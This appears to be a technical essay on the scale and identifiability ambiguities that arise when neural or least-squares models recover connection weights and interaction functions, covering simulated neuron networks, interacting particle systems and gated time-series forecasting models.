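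Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, tested this on simulated neurons. The activity $x_i$ of each neuron changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=s_i\tanh(x_i)-\frac{x_i}{\tau_i}+g\sum_j W_{ij}\,\psi(x_j)+\eta_i(t).$$

The first term lets a neuron reinforce its own activity, the second makes activity decay, and $\eta_i$ is random noise, which is absent from several runs. The sum collects the input from other neurons. The sender excites the receiver if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The gain $g$ is 10 in every run. In the baseline run, $\psi$ is also $\tanh$, which rises steeply through zero and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. That run has four types of neuron with different values of $\tau$ and $s$.

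To predict the rate, they trained a *graph neural network*, a neural network that combines signals arriving along the links of a graph:

$$\hat r_i=\hat\phi(a_i,x_i)+\sum_j \hat W_{ij}\,\hat\psi(x_j).$$

Here $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\psi$ are small neural networks, and $\hat W$ holds one adjustable number for every ordered pair of neurons. Each neuron also has two learned numbers, $a_i$, which let the single function $\hat\phi$ take a different shape for each type of neuron. The model has no separate gain, so the product $\hat W\hat\psi$ has to include the factor of 10.

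### The five terms of the loss

Training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(\hat r_i-\frac{dx_i}{dt}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_i\hat\phi(a_i,0)^2+\beta\sum_i\Big[\frac{\partial\hat\phi}{\partial x}\Big]_+^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Big[-\frac{\partial\hat\psi}{\partial x}\Big]_+^2+\zeta\,\|\hat W\|,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is the prediction error. The $\alpha$ term pushes an inactive neuron without input to stay inactive. It also prevents the additive exchange described in the previous section, because a constant added to $\hat\psi$ would have to reappear with the opposite sign in $\hat\phi(a_i,0)$.

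The $\beta$ term discourages self-dynamics that increase with activity, to prevent runaway activity. Allier and colleagues used it only in the run with external input. It is an odd choice for that simulation because the self-dynamics of one of the four neuron types, $-x+2\tanh x$, increase near zero. The $\gamma$ term penalises a response function wherever it decreases. The $\zeta$ term favours small weights and is meant to set unnecessary ones to zero. Allier and colleagues switched it off in the baseline.

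The baseline had 1,000 fully connected neurons and 100,000 time points. Allier and colleagues plotted the learned weights against the true ones and fitted a line, which had an $R^2$ of 1.00 and a slope of 0.99. With 8,000 neurons, 64 million weights and some noise, both values were 1.00. The learned functions were also close to the true ones. For one neuron type, an automated search for short formulas described the learned self-dynamics as $-0.998x+1.996\tanh x$, and the true function was $-x+2\tanh x$.

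### Where the slope of 0.99 comes from

Multiplying every weight by $c$ and dividing $\hat\psi$ by $c$ changes no prediction, so the predictions don't determine the slope of $\hat\psi$. For example, training could return $\hat\psi=2.5\tanh$ and weights four times the true weights $W$, and their product would still be the correct $10\,W\tanh$.

| Step | Response function | Weights | Slope | $R^2$ |
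|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | $2.5\tanh$ | $4W$ | 4 | 1 |
| Scale the response to a maximum of 1 | $\tanh$ | $10W$ | 10 | 1 |
| Divide the weights by the known gain of 10 | $\tanh$ | $W$ | 1 | 1 |

The $R^2$ of a fitted line is the share of the variance that the line explains. Points that lie exactly on a line give an $R^2$ of 1 however steep the line is, so it does not measure scale. An $R^2$ measured against the line of equality would depend on scale. For weights that average zero, it would be $1-(c-1)^2$, which is $-8$ for the untreated weights in the table.

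Allier and colleagues took both steps. They plot $\hat\psi$ scaled to a maximum of 1 and report the slope "given $g_i=10$". *Figure 2*, the notebook by Allier, Innerberger and Saalfeld that reproduces the baseline, also turns on a weight correction before comparing the weights. These conventions are sensible for a simulation, but they require knowing the simulator's gain and the height at which its response levels off. Someone with a real recording usually knows neither and can report the weights only in arbitrary units, though the ratio of two weights would still be meaningful.

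The maximum is also a somewhat unreliable reference point. If activity never exceeded 1, $\tanh$ would reach only 0.76 in the data. Scaling that value up to 1 would give a slope of 0.76, even though the model would be perfect over the observed range.

A high $R^2$ also reflects accuracy on strong connections more than on typical ones. Allier and colleagues drew the true weights from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few values far larger than the rest, and those few largely determine both $R^2$ and the slope. Reporting the error on a weight of median size as well would be useful.

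The constant $c$ can be negative, which matters more here than in the epidemic model because the sign of a weight is supposed to distinguish excitation from inhibition. Flipping the signs of both $\hat W$ and $\hat\psi$ would relabel every excitatory connection as inhibitory. The $\gamma$ term prevents this by penalising $-\tanh$, which decreases everywhere. Whether extra activity in neuron $j$ speeds up or slows down neuron $i$ is the same for every $c$, because it depends on $W_{ij}$ times the slope of $\psi$. The penalty only makes the sign of the weight match the direction of that effect.

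That works as long as the response rises everywhere. In the most complicated run, where the penalty was strongest, one true response function was $\tanh x-0.04x$, which falls once $x$ exceeds about 2.3. A connection with this response excites at low activity and inhibits at high activity, so neither "excitatory" nor "inhibitory" describes it.

Forecasts don't help find the scale. Allier and colleagues started the baseline model from new initial activity and fed its predictions back into it. The $R^2$ of the predicted activity was 0.94 after 400 steps and 0.36 after 800. But when they removed about three quarters of the connections and changed the proportions of the neuron types, the same learned functions gave an $R^2$ of 0.996 after 800 steps. The drop to 0.36 is therefore probably due more to small errors growing quickly in the original network than to the parts being wrong.

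They also trained a model that ignores neuron types, by giving every neuron the same $a_i$. The $R^2$ of the weights fell to 0.92 and the slope to 0.93. Rescaling cannot explain the lower $R^2$. A single function cannot describe the self-dynamics of four neuron types, and the weights absorbed part of the error.

### Counting the free scales

The baseline has one free constant because all neurons share a response function. More flexible models have more.

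| Response function | Change that leaves predictions the same | Free constants |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all neurons | Multiply all weights by $c$ | 1 |
| Differs by sender | Multiply all weights out of neuron $j$ by $c_j$ | One per sender |
| Differs by receiver | Multiply all weights into neuron $i$ by $c_i$ | One per receiver |
| Differs by pair | Multiply each weight by its own $c_{ij}$ | One per connection |

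In each case the response function is divided by the same constant. In the last case, only weights of zero can be interpreted on their own.

Allier and colleagues tested the second case with four types of sender, whose true responses were $\tanh x$, $\tanh(x/2)$, $\tanh(x/4)$ and $\tanh(x/8)$. The learned function $\hat\psi(a_j,x_j)$ can differ between senders only through the two numbers $a_j$. Every four epochs (passes through the training data), they group neurons with similar self-dynamics and give each group a common value of $a$. Once all the neurons of a type have the same $a$, they must share a response function, which reduces 1,000 possible constants to four.

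The loss does not determine those four scales, because the sparsity penalty was off and the $\gamma$ term is zero for any rising function, whatever its height. Scaling each curve to a maximum of 1 would make things worse, because $\tanh(x/8)$ only reaches 0.55 between $-5$ and $5$. The weights from those senders would be 55% of their true size, while the weights from the first type would be correct. Even so, the reported weights had an $R^2$ and a slope of 0.99, and the formula search found four curves that all level off at 1. Since the predictions do not depend on the relative scales, these must have come from the way training proceeded or from a correction afterwards.

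When the response depends on the types of both neurons, four types give 16 functions and 16 free constants. The $R^2$ was again 0.99 and the slope 1.03, but some of the functions were noticeably wrong. For one pair of types, the true function was $\tanh(0.25x)-0.027x$ and the formula search returned $\tanh(0.163x)$, whose slope at zero is 27% too low. The overall $R^2$ is not very sensitive to such errors. If the large weights are spread evenly over the 16 groups, the scales of the groups can scatter by about 10% before $R^2$ drops below 0.99. Fitting a separate line to each group would be a better test.

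### A third factor for external input

In the last run, an external input multiplies everything that a neuron receives. Allier and Saalfeld, in *Figure 3*, the notebook for this run, write the learned interaction term as

$$\hat\Omega_i(t)\sum_j\hat W_{ij}\,\hat\psi(a_j,x_j).$$

The input $\Omega_i(t)$ varies over time for 1,024 neurons arranged on a grid and is always 1 for another 1,024 neurons. A third neural network learns $\hat\Omega$ as a function of position and time.

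A third factor, $\hat\Omega_i$, adds more free scales, because doubling it for one neuron on the grid and halving all the weights into that neuron leaves every prediction the same. If the model holds $\hat\Omega$ at 1 for the other half of the neurons, their incoming weights don't have this ambiguity. Those weights don't fix the scale for the grid neurons, because each neuron has its own row of weights. Using them to set that scale requires a further assumption, for example that incoming weights are about equally large on average in both halves.

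In practice $\hat\Omega$ is a smooth function of position, which makes it hard for the model to give each neuron an unrelated constant, but it could still scale the whole grid by a single constant. Allier and colleagues nevertheless recovered the input with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02, and the weights with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 0.94. Weights that are slightly too small and an input that is slightly too large are what we would expect if a constant factor had moved from the weights to the input, though differences this small could have other causes. Computing the slope of the weights separately for the two halves would help to show whether this happened. A real experiment could fix the constant by including a period with no stimulus and setting $\hat\Omega$ to 1 there.

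### Penalising the weights alone

The external-input run used the sparsity penalty $\zeta\|\hat W\|$, which makes the scale problem worse because it applies to only one factor. Dividing every weight by 10 and multiplying $\hat\psi$ by 10 cuts the penalty by 90% without changing the prediction error. Using 100 instead cuts it by 99%. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights drift towards zero for as long as training continues.

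This drift doesn't make the network sparser, because all the weights shrink in proportion. It also weakens the pressure towards sparsity, because the same relative change in the weights now reduces the penalty by less. With a small $\zeta$, the drift may be slow enough not to matter. Allier and colleagues recovered the weights accurately with $\zeta = 10^{-5}$ in the sparse run, where only 5% of the connections existed. It is safer to fix the size of $\hat\psi$ first, so that the penalty can promote sparsity.

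Penalising both factors sets a scale because the penalty then has a minimum. If the penalty is $\zeta\|W\|/c+\lambda c\|\psi\|$, the best constant is $c=\sqrt{\zeta\|W\|/(\lambda\|\psi\|)}$, which depends on the chosen penalty strengths $\zeta$ and $\lambda$.

### Free scales at both ends of a connection

Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld, in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, applied a similar method to a simulation of the fruit fly's visual system, with 13,741 neurons of 65 types and about 434,000 connections. They told the model which neurons are connected but not how strongly. The model predicts the rate of change of a neuron's voltage $v_i$ as

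$$f\Big(v_i,\;a_i,\;\sum_j\hat W_{ij}\,g(v_j,a_j)^2,\;I_i(t)\Big),$$

where $I_i$ is the visual input. Because the summed message is now an input to a learned function, $f$ can undo any rescaling of it. The weights therefore have a free constant for every receiver as well as for every sender.

As Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld explain in *GNN Results*, the raw weights differ from the true ones by a scaling for each neuron, and they correct for it after training:

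$$W^{\text{corr}}_{ij}=-\,\hat W_{ij}\;\frac{\partial f/\partial m_i}{s_f(i)}\;s_g(j).$$

Here $m_i$ is the summed message, $s_f(i)$ is the slope of $f$ in the neuron's own voltage, and $s_g(j)$ is the slope of the sender's response, with both slopes measured over the neuron's usual voltage range. In the simulator, a neuron's voltage decays at rate $1/\tau_i$ and its input is scaled by the same factor, so the true ratio of $f$'s slope in the message to its slope in voltage is $-1$. If the learned $f$ responds to messages six times too weakly and the weights are six times too large, the ratio is $-1/6$ and the correction divides the weights by six. The factor $s_g(j)$ makes the same kind of correction for the sender's response, whose true slope is 1 above zero. As with the gain of 10, the correction relies on knowing the form of the equation.

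The corrected weights had an $R^2$ of 0.93 and a slope of 0.94 when the simulation had no noise. At the highest noise level, both were 0.99. Noise probably helps because it changes each neuron's activity independently, which adds combinations of activity that the visual input alone would not produce.

In *Agentic Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld trained the same model from different random starting points and found that it could forecast accurately with the wrong connections. With default settings and no noise, the $R^2$ of the weights averaged 0.64 over five starts. At high noise, most starts gave more than 0.99, but about a quarter gave only about 0.20. Free scales probably did not cause these errors, because $R^2$ ignores an overall scale and the correction handles the scale of each neuron.

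An AI coding agent then searched 600 settings and raised the noise-free average to 0.92, with little variation between starts. It found that, without noise, the sparsity penalty on the weights lowered $R^2$ from 0.90 to 0.76. However, the search compared settings by how well they recovered the true weights, which is impossible for a real brain. Someone with real recordings could still check whether different starts agree.

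In the noisy conditions, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld's *GNN Training* also penalised the parameters of both neural networks and added a term that pulls $g$ towards a set value at a reference voltage. This term limits the scale of every sender's response during training, so the weights cannot keep shrinking without raising the loss. The receivers' scales still need the later correction.

In *GNN + INR*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld also tried to learn the visual input along with everything else. In this model, $f$ can compensate for a change in the input's scale, offset or sign. They therefore fitted one straight line between the learned and true input before computing $R^2$, which was 0.67.

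### Alternating least squares

Other work represents the response function as a weighted sum of preset curves, which simplifies fitting and allows proofs. In *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks*, Lang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study agents that influence each other through an interaction kernel $\Phi$, a shared function of the difference between their states. The state $x_i$ of agent $i$ changes at the rate $\sum_j a_{ij}\Phi(x_j-x_i)$ plus noise, with non-negative weights $a_{ij}$. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* adds a local term $L(x_i)$ for the self-dynamics.

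The error is a complicated function of all the unknowns together, but if all except one group are held fixed, finding that group is an ordinary least-squares problem. The method therefore alternates:

1. With $L$ and $\Phi$ fixed, find the non-negative weights into each agent that best fit its observed changes.
2. Divide each agent's row of weights by the square root of its sum of squares, so that every row has norm 1.
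3. With the weights and $L$ fixed, fit the coefficients of $\Phi$.
4. With the weights and $\Phi$ fixed, fit the coefficients of $L$, and repeat from the first step until little changes.

A second version fits $L$ and $\Phi$ together. It lets the strength of the shared local function vary between agents and stores those strengths on the otherwise empty diagonal of the weight matrix. It normalises the diagonal separately, dividing all the strengths by one number so that the diagonal has norm 1.

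The paper proves that with unlimited data, only one normalised model can fit perfectly, provided the data are varied enough. Roughly, "varied enough" means that if two kernels are uncorrelated over the data, the influences they produce can never cancel, whatever the weights. The learned kernel can be written as $q$ times the true kernel plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The difference between the learned and true predictions for agent $i$ is then the true kernel with weights $q\,\hat a_{ij}-a_{ij}$ plus the remainder with weights $\hat a_{ij}$. In a perfect fit these two terms add up to zero, and since they cannot cancel, each must be zero. So the remainder vanishes, and $q\,\hat a_{ij}=a_{ij}$ for every pair. The normalisation then gives $q=1$.

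In simulations with ten agents, both versions recovered the weights and functions accurately from 500 trajectories, and the second version needed only six rounds. Without noise, and with the right preset curves, the errors shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories. With noise and unnecessary extra curves, the error in the weights kept shrinking, but the errors in the two functions levelled off. When the true system had a local term, leaving it out of the model distorted the weights, much as ignoring neuron types did for Allier and colleagues.

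### When normalising every row is too much

The proof leaves one unknown number $q$, shared by all agents, and the norm of a single row is enough to determine it. But the method fixes the norm of every row. Lang and colleagues also do this, although they describe the freedom as one constant $\lambda$ that multiplies all the weights and divides the kernel. For ten agents, the method imposes ten conditions when one would determine the constant. The other nine are assumptions about the system, namely that every agent receives the same total input, measured by the sum of squared weights.

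If the true rows have different norms, normalising them changes the predictions. Take two agents whose true rows have norms 2 and 0.5 and whose neighbours are otherwise similar. After normalisation, both rows have norm 1 and share one kernel. The least-squares fit multiplies that kernel by 1.25, the average of the two norms, which makes the first agent's predicted input 37.5% too weak and the second agent's 150% too strong. When the true norms are equal, normalisation doesn't affect the fit, so comparing the prediction error with and without it is a simple check of the assumption.

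The published simulations could not reveal this problem because they drew the true weights at random and row-normalised them before generating the data, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

The data are enough to recover how large one agent's weights are relative to another's. Lang and colleagues' second algorithm first estimates, for each agent, every product of a weight and a kernel coefficient, then splits the products into factors. All agents share the kernel, so if one agent's products are four times as large as another's, its weights are also four times as large. This takes more data than estimating the factors directly, because ten agents and ten preset curves give roughly 1,000 products but only about 110 weights and coefficients. Lang and colleagues also mention a simpler remedy, which is to divide the whole matrix by a single number, its overall norm. The second version already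 treats the diagonal this way, which preserves the relative strengths of the local terms.

Row normalisation would be exactly right if every agent had its own kernel for incoming influence, as in the third row of the table of free scales. Lang and colleagues also treat an intermediate case where agents belong to a few types and the kernel depends on the receiver's type. Each type then has one free constant, so normalising every row still assumes that agents of the same type receive equal input.

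The choice of preset curves matters when someone interprets the weights. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* applies the method to electrical recordings from inside the brains of 22 people with epilepsy, taken during seizures. Four different sets of curves gave almost the same median error in predicting the next time step, between 2.293% and 2.296% of the signal's standard deviation, but visibly different learned weight matrices. The paper therefore divides the recording channels into two regions, the tissue where seizures start and the rest, and summarizes the weights as net flow. A channel's net flow is the total weight coming in from the other region minus the total weight going out to it. In 15 of the 22 patients, net flow was negative in the region where seizures start for all four sets of curves, which fits the expectation that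 this region drives the rest.

Net flow was much more consistent than the individual weights, but it depends on the normalisation. If each region had only one channel, each row would contain a single weight, normalisation would set both weights to 1, and net flow would be zero however strongly one region drove the other. With many channels the effect is less extreme, but a channel that receives little input still gets a row with the same norm as one that receives a lot. All four sets of curves went through the same normalisation, so their agreement cannot show whether it distorted the result. Refitting the recordings with one overall norm would test for this distortion.

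## Gated time-series models: when the inputs move together

In the simulated networks, the states of a node and its neighbours varied almost independently, so only constants in the products were left undetermined. Variables in records of markets, weather and politics are rarely so independent. For example, stock markets rise and fall together, and hot days tend to be sunny. When the inputs of a product move together, the undetermined constant can become an undetermined function, and fixing the scale does not remove it.

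*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies this problem in neural networks that forecast time series. These networks can indicate that one variable changes the effect of another, for example that nitrogen dioxide affects ozone differently on hot days. The paper examines when such a finding is a property of the data and when it depends on the particular training run.

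### Base functions and gates

An autoregressive model predicts a variable from the recent past of several variables. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, gave each variable its own small neural network and added up the outputs. In an additive model, the effect of one variable cannot depend on another. Kuskova and colleagues therefore multiply each effect by *gates*, which are positive functions of other variables. Their model, G-NAVAR, predicts the target $x_i$ at time $t$ as

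$$\hat x_{i,t}=\beta_i+\sum_j f_{ij}(x_j)\prod_{k\in M_{ij}} g_{ijk}(x_k),$$

where $x_j$ and $x_k$ stand for the last $K$ values of each variable. The base function $f_{ij}$ gives the effect of source $j$. The set $M_{ij}$ lists its modulators, the variables that strengthen or weaken this effect through the gates $g_{ijk}$. Because each gate is the exponential of a neural network's output, it is always positive. It can shrink an effect almost to nothing or multiply it, but it cannot reverse it.

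Any product of a base function and its gates stays the same if we multiply the factors by positive constants whose product is one (the familiar scale freedom), reorder the gates, or add or delete a gate that always equals one.

Kuskova and colleagues remove the scale freedom by requiring each gate to average 1 over the data. For example, a gate that is 0.5 on cold days and 1.5 on hot days obeys this rule if half the days are hot. To remove gates that do nothing, they allow a model to list a modulator only if the product changes with it. The order of the gates needs no rule because reordering them only changes their labels.

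But the mean-one rule depends on the data. At a site where three quarters of the days are hot, the same gate averages 1.25, so the rule rescales its values to 0.4 and 1.2 and makes the base function 25% larger. The normalised base functions therefore differ between the two sites even though the chemistry is the same. A fair comparison would average the gates over the same distribution of temperatures.

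### What the theorem requires

Kuskova and colleagues prove that two normalised models that make the same predictions have the same modulators, base functions and gates, given unlimited data and three further conditions.

One assumption is that the contributions of different sources are separable. If two sources share a modulator $x_m$, adding a function of $x_m$ to one contribution and subtracting it from the other leaves the total unchanged, even if all the variables are independent. Correlated sources cause a similar problem, because a model can attribute the part of one source's effect that is predictable from the other to that other source. The theorem rules out both problems by assuming that contributions of the permitted kinds, once centred, sum to zero only if each of them is zero. This holds when the variables are independent and no variable appears in two products.

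The support must also be full, meaning that every combination of values of a source and its modulators, within their ranges, has to be possible. This makes it possible to change one variable at a time in the separation argument.

The last condition is that the functions are continuous and no base function is zero throughout an interval. If a base function were zero everywhere, its gates would not affect the model's output. Because the functions are continuous, two models that agree on typical data also agree at every point of the support.

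The proof applies these conditions in turn. Separability determines each product, and the modulators that matter are the variables that the product changes with. The separation argument determines each gate up to a constant factor, which the mean-one rule sets to 1. Dividing the product by the gates gives the base function.

A second result allows two sources to share a modulator. It splits each product into parts that depend on single variables, pairs and larger groups, and attributes to a source only the parts that involve it. This requires the split to be unique. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, 2023) prove that a unique split exists for dependent inputs as long as no group of inputs determines another and their dependence is not degenerate in a more general sense. With shared modulators, Kuskova and colleagues prove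 only that the data determine which variables modulate which sources, not that they determine the shapes of the gates.

Neither result covers a variable that is a source and also modulates another source. Temperature could easily be both, since it can affect ozone directly and also change the effect of nitrogen dioxide. Write $f_j$ for the base function of source $j$, $g_k$ for its gate and $f_k$ for the direct effect of the modulator. Then for any constant $c$,

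$$f_j\,g_k+f_k=(f_j+c)\,g_k+(f_k-c\,g_k).$$

Both sides have the form of the model and the same mean-one gate, so no data can distinguish them. This resembles the exchange between self-dynamics and interaction in the network models. Even if source $j$ has no effect ($f_j=0$), the fitted model can contain a constant base $c$ and a gate of any shape for that source, with the direct effect of $k$ cancelling their product. So a gate that varies strongly doesn't prove that one variable modulates another. The result on shared modulators therefore defines modulation as a part of the product that depends jointly on the source and the modulator.

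### When one input determines another

The simplest failure of the support condition involves only two factors. In the opening example, $a(x)=1+x$ and $b(y)=2y$. If $y$ always equals $x$ in the data, dividing the first factor by $1+x$ and multiplying the second by $1+y$ gives $1$ and $2y(1+y)$, which have the same product as the original factors on the data.

| $x$ | $y$ | Occurs in the data | Original product | Altered product |
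|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | no | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 8 | 4 |

Both variables matter in the original model, but $x$ has no effect in the altered one. As in the earlier discussion of support, any function $u$ that is never zero gives an equivalent pair, $a(x)u(x)$ and $b(y)/u(y)$. Unlike a free constant, which is a single number, $u$ has a separate value at every $x$, so a rule about the average of a factor removes only one degree of freedom.

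Kuskova and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gates. Suppose $x_\ell=\alpha x_k$ throughout the data, and the two gates are proportional to $e^{ax_k}$ and $e^{bx_\ell}$. Their product is proportional to $e^{(a+\alpha b)x_k}$, so the data constrain only $a+\alpha b$. The table shows four equivalent models for $\alpha=2$ when $x_k$ is standard normal and every gate averages 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a+2b$ | Apparent mechanism | Size of base function |
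|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only $x_k$ modulates | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Only $x_\ell$ modulates | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Both strengthen the effect | 0.78 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | $x_k$ strengthens it, $x_\ell$ weakens it | 7.4 |

The base function changes size to offset the normalising constants of the two gates, which change with $a$ and $b$. So even the scale of the base function is unknown, although each gate satisfies the mean-one rule. A stricter rule, such as dropping $x_\ell$ from the model, could pick one row, but the choice would be a convention. More data could distinguish the four rows only if it included observations in which $x_\ell$ differs from $2x_k$.

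Two inputs are rarely exact copies in real data, and the freedom to trade one gate's exponent against the other's shrinks gradually as their correlation falls. Suppose that two standardised modulators have correlation $\rho$, and that a model raises one gate's exponent by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The logarithm of the product changes by $0.5(x_k-x_\ell)$, which has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is about 0.71 for uncorrelated modulators but only 0.07 at a correlation of 0.99. The variance is therefore 100 times smaller, so detecting the error takes roughly 100 times as many observations, and at a correlation of exactly 1 it can't be detected with any number of observations.

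Sums of learned functions have the same weakness, which statisticians call *concurvity*. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of housing data in which the average number of rooms and the average number of bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. An additive model can add a function of one to its prediction and subtract the best matching function of the other, which changes both learned curves but hardly changes the predictions. In a simulation from *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025), the outcome depends on a variable $X_5$ that is nearly equal to $X_3^2$. A model that used $X_5$ had a test error of 0.528, and one that used $X_3$ instead had 0.539, so accuracy hardly distinguished the two.

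Penalising correlation between the learned functions doesn't fully solve this. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) tested such a penalty on two perfectly correlated inputs. The learned functions became uncorrelated, but a plot of one against the other still showed a clear nonlinear relationship. Zhang and colleagues found the same at a correlation of 0.9 and suggested penalising nonlinear dependence as well.

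Collapsed support can even hide how many variables interact. If $x_3$ always equals $x_1$, the three-way product $x_1x_2x_3$ is the same as $x_1^2x_2$, which involves only two variables. Kuskova and colleagues leave open when data can determine the order of an interaction.

### Effective rank

Since the support depends only on the inputs, researchers can examine it before training anything. Kuskova and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the recent values of all candidate modulators, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and calculate the *effective rank*

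$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along different directions. The effective rank is $n$ if all $n$ eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. For two standardised variables with correlation $\rho$ and a single lag, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, so the effective rank is $2/(1+\rho^2)$. The last column of the table, calculated as above, gives the number of observations needed to separate two exponential gates, relative to the number needed when the modulators are uncorrelated.

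| Correlation | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.47 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99, 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1.00 | no number suffices |

The effective rank barely changes over the last three rows, where the difficulty changes most. Its formula squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the large ones, but two gates become exchangeable when a single eigenvalue approaches zero. The smallest eigenvalue therefore seems more relevant for detecting exchangeable gates, and its eigenvector would also show which variables can replace each other. Kuskova and colleagues chose effective rank over the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue because that ratio ignores all the others.

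With many candidate variables, effective rank can miss an exact copy. Suppose ten standardised variables are independent except that two are identical. The eigenvalues are 2, 0 and eight ones, so the effective rank is $100/12\approx 8.3$ out of 10. This is high even though the gates of the two identical variables are interchangeable.

Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge that the measure detects only linear dependence. If $x_k$ has a standard normal distribution and $x_\ell$ is $x_k^2$ standardised, the two are uncorrelated and the effective rank is 2, the maximum. But $x_k$ determines $x_\ell$, so a model can move any function of $x_\ell$ from one gate to the other.

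A low effective rank can also be a false alarm. Two independent variables with variances of 1 and 100 have an effective rank of 1.02, although a model can still separate their gates. Standardising the variables fixes this, but persistence over time also lowers the effective rank. With two lags, two independent series whose successive values have a correlation of 0.8 have an effective rank of only 2.4 out of a possible 4. The correlation within each series makes its own gate's shape harder to learn, but doesn't allow an exchange with the other gate.

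### What the simulations recovered

Kuskova and colleagues simulated a target that depends on four independent series:

$$x_{1}=f(x_2)\,g(x_3)+h(x_4)\,k(x_5)+0.3\,x_2'+\text{noise},$$

where $x_2'$ is the value of $x_2$ two steps back. The modulator of $x_2$ is $x_3$, and the modulator of $x_4$ is $x_5$. Training included a penalty on gates that depart from 1, which discourages unnecessary modulators. A run was a success if it found both true ones.

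With 1,000 time steps, none of five runs succeeded. Four succeeded with 5,000 steps, and all five did with 25,000 and with 100,000. The gate shapes improved less. From the smallest data set to the largest, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.15 for the gate driven by $x_5$, but only from 0.31 to 0.27 for the gate driven by $x_3$.

Kuskova and colleagues attribute the remaining error to smoothing over a finite range of data. The term $0.3\,x_2'$ may also contribute, because it has no gate in the simulated system, whereas G-NAVAR applies the same gate to everything that comes from $x_2$. G-NAVAR therefore cannot represent the true system exactly, and the mismatch affects $x_2$, the source whose gate improved least.

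The gates improved prediction. With 100,000 time steps, the mean squared error on new data was 0.0102 for G-NAVAR and 0.1716 for an additive model without gates. Noise alone accounts for 0.01. The additive model did no better on its training data, so overfitting does not explain its error. If $f$ averages zero and the gate $g$ averages one, the best additive approximation to $f(x_2)g(x_3)$ is $f(x_2)$, so the remainder $f(x_2)\,(g(x_3)-1)$ always becomes error.

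The successful runs do not show that the theorem's guarantee applied. The additive model has 517 parameters, which matches one intercept plus 4 networks of 129 parameters each. G-NAVAR has 2,065, which matches one intercept plus 16 such networks. This suggests that G-NAVAR has four base functions and twelve gates, one for every ordered pair of sources. If so, every source could modulate every other, and both theorems exclude that case. Training still found the right modulators, perhaps because the penalty on gates favoured the simpler explanation.

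Kuskova and colleagues then made $x_3$ and $x_5$ increasingly correlated, with 25,000 time steps and ten seeds. Recovery was erratic at intermediate correlations, and at correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of the ten runs found both modulators. By the estimate above, 25,000 observations at a correlation of 0.99 distinguish the gates only about as well as 250 uncorrelated ones, and every run had already failed with 1,000.

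The effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54 over this sweep, out of a maximum of 4. It starts below 4 because each series is persistent. Kuskova and colleagues describe the collapse as the point where the rank approaches 2, the number of lags, but 2 is not a reliable boundary. Their final value is below 2, and if the rank falls in proportion to $1/(1+\rho^2)$, as in the example with one lag, it passes 2 at a correlation of about 0.7.

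### Agreement between seeds

The *two-seed check* of Kuskova and colleagues is the repeated-training test with just two runs, each with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting parameters. If the two runs learn different modulators, nobody should interpret those modulators.

Agreement between runs is again weaker evidence, because both can be wrong in the same way. The true modulator may be missing from the list of candidates, or the true interaction may involve more variables than the model allows. The penalty can also produce agreement. If two gates are exchangeable but one has a smaller penalty, every run may converge to that one.

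Disagreement can have several causes too. Kuskova and colleagues ran a second comparison with independent inputs, using five seeds at each of 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 time steps. G-NAVAR found the right structure in 12 of 15 runs, and all three failures had the same seed. The support was full, so collapsed support cannot explain the failures. Four of the ten possible pairs of seeds include the bad one, so the two-seed check would have found disagreement 40% of the time, even though the other seeds found the modulators reliably. Comparing the two runs' losses would help, because disagreement indicates ambiguity only if both runs fit about equally well.

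In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) similarly treat instability in explanations of how language models work as a possible symptom of non-identifiability. They measure separately how much of it comes from resampling the data and how much from the choice of method.

The check is more informative with more seeds. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova trained an additive model without gates on 23 variables from 113 countries, with some correlations as high as 0.9 (*Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, 2026). The main run kept 84 relationships that mattered for forecasting. Over five seeds, 92 relationships appeared at least once, but only 49 appeared every time. The effect of nonviolent protest campaigns on democracy appeared under three of the five seeds. In three of the ten pairs of seeds, both seeds would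 have included this effect, so a two-seed check could well have missed the instability.

### Air quality, development and market volatility

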